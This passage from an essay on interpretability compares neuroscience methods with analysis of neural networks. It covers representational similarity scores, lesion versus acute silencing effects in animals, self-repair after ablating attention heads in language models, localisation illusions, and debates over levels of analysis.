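where $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong architectures. If the right one scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the result is 0.14. Images of textures and noise gave lower values than photographs or images of synthetic objects for every target, even in early layers. These are the 135 images that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. Each of the other sets had at least 3,000, so the small number may be partly to blame.

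Because nobody expects a candidate to have exactly the brain's architecture, researchers are more likely to ask whether the brain uses a general kind of operation, such as convolution or attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, leaving out any candidate identical to the target. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost every layer. The difference between their averages was not significant in 10 target layers with linear prediction and 15 with CKA. A researcher who tested only a few networks could easily have chosen the wrong group.

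AlexNet, an older convolutional network, also predicted recordings from macaques about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Brain-Score corrects for noise in the recordings. Still, they suggest that a network's score might not be much higher even if the monkey's visual cortex had that network's architecture. Many vision models may therefore score similarly because the method is limited, rather than because they are equally good.

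Han and colleagues also interpret their results more hopefully, since the methods usually worked in these ideal conditions and improved with realistic images and more recorded units. But they recommend testing architecture separately, partly with images designed to distinguish two architectures. For example, distant parts of an image should affect each other's processing in a densely connected layer but not in one with only local connections.

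### When a removed part is not missed

Removing or silencing a part seems to give more direct evidence than a score. In brains, however, the result can depend on whether the change is temporary or permanent. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes an example from Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard, where researchers had trained rats to press a lever in a particular pattern. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could no longer do it. Then Ölveczky accidentally damaged this area in one rat and decided to destroy it completely. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it had not practised since the injury. Repeating this in more rats gave the same result.

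*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reported these results together with the zebra finch experiments, in which suddenly silencing a brain region called Nif ruined the song but permanently damaging it did not. Nif sends signals to neurons essential for singing, so a sudden change in Nif can disturb those neurons even if the song does not depend on Nif itself.

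The bird may recover because other circuits adjust to the loss of Nif, so the recovery does not show that Nif normally contributes nothing. The result also depends on the details of the intervention. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, experimenters used light to disturb the fibres from Nif to the song area HVC for a fifth of a second during singing, and found no significant change in the songs of four birds.

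In language models, removing a part can instead make it seem less important than it is. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers remove attention heads, later parts of the model partly compensate, and that the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the correct next word, and a later head subtracts 2 points when the word already has strong support. If researchers remove the first head, the later one subtracts nothing. The score falls from 1 to 0, so the first head seems to contribute 1 point instead of 3.

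A songbird's brain and a language model can both keep working after losing a part, but the model compensates immediately, with the same weights, while the brain may need time to adjust. A researcher who compared only the final behaviour could mistake these for the same kind of robustness.

Combining several interventions can reveal more than a single intervention can. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a region of the mouse motor cortex that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side of the brain, its preparatory activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. This suggests that each side can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other.

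Another danger is what machine-learning researchers call a localisation illusion, in which an intervention wrongly links part of a network to a function. Suppose unit 1 outputs 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but no later unit uses its output. Unit 2 outputs 0 for both animals, though a negative output would make later units respond as they do to a dog. The network distinguishes cats from dogs using other units.

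A researcher might test the direction $(1, 1)$, which gives the two units equal weight. The activity is $(1, 0)$ for a cat and $(-1, 0)$ for a dog. Replacing the cat's component along this direction with the dog's changes the activity from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$. Unit 2 is now negative, so the network may answer "dog". The intervention works as the researcher hoped, even though neither unit normally helps the network decide.

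According to The Transmitter, researchers can also change a specific behaviour by editing weights outside the part identified as responsible for it. Controlling a behaviour from one part of a network therefore doesn't establish that the network normally produces it there. Ölveczky makes much the same point about controlling brain circuits with light.

### Whether one can skip the parts

One response to these difficulties is to compare brains and networks only at higher levels. A programmer can understand *Space Invaders* without knowing anything about transistors, and the same program can run on a computer with a different design. Similarly, researchers can often change the function that a network's units apply, retrain it and get much the same behaviour. If the details of the units matter so little, comparing them with neurons may be a waste of effort.

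*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, replies that programmers can ignore transistors only because engineers designed computers that way. Each level of a computer hides its details behind a stable interface. Nobody designed such interfaces in the brain, where learning can change behaviour only by changing how neurons connect and fire. Training an artificial network similarly adjusts its parts to improve the behaviour of the whole. The essay therefore argues that studying the tuning of individual parts and the effects of removing them should reveal more about brains and trained networks than about chips, and gives concept cells as an example.

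Both views have some support from trained networks. The language models that copied a name from earlier in a sentence kept much the same algorithm while the heads that carried it out changed, as one would expect if researchers can study an algorithm separately from its parts. But two induction circuits can make the same prediction in different ways, and researchers need to examine or change their parts to tell them apart. Researchers also have to infer the brain's algorithm from its behaviour and parts, because they can't read it the way a programmer reads source code. Comparing whole populations isn't a reliable shortcut, since Han and colleagues often couldn't distinguish convolution from attention with the scores they tested.

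The essay's prediction also holds only in part. Olah and colleagues built working curve detectors by hand from their description of the trained ones, which is far more than Jonas and Kording's analyses achieved with the chip. But removing one part at a time gave Fakhar and Hilgetag misleading results in a network that nobody had designed in levels. Grid-like tuning was also a poor guide to which units a trained network used for path integration. In a system without clean interfaces, researchers may learn more about the system's behaviour from a part's tuning, but the effects of removing that part can spread further.

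Connecting the levels therefore seems better than choosing one. *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning* proposes starting with a behaviour, finding an algorithm that explains it, and relating each part of the algorithm to brain measurements. Researchers can then break those parts down further where a question requires it.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge by analysing the fruit fly circuit that tracks the direction the animal faces, which has fewer than a hundred neurons. The study worked out the circuit's effective structure from its wiring, then searched for connection strengths that would make it behave like a ring attractor. The result is encouraging, although the circuit is tiny and neuroscientists already had a theory of what to look for. Because the search selected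 strengths that worked, the result shows that the wiring could support a ring attractor, but not that the fly uses those strengths.

### Methods that every science uses

Another objection is that the parallels between neuroscience and interpretability are superficial, because nearly all experimental science involves removing a part to see what happens. Yuri Lazebnik made fun of the method in a 2002 essay about biologists trying to understand a radio. They shoot metal particles at many identical radios and note which broken parts go with which faults. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. She finds that all the computers with a faulty picture have damaged video cards, but she does not learn from this how a computer works.

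The objection is right about the methods. Even the methods' failures are not unique to brains and networks, since *A dynamical perspective* compares research on gene regulation in single cells to the microprocessor study. The objection also weakens the evidence from some apparent similarities in the findings, because if a chip has rhythms and tuned parts, finding them in both a brain and a network is poor evidence that the two work alike.

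But the objection is weaker against findings that the method would not produce in just any system. Researchers can check this by applying the method to a system that lacks the property they are looking for, as Ding and colleagues did with their simulated simple and complex cells.
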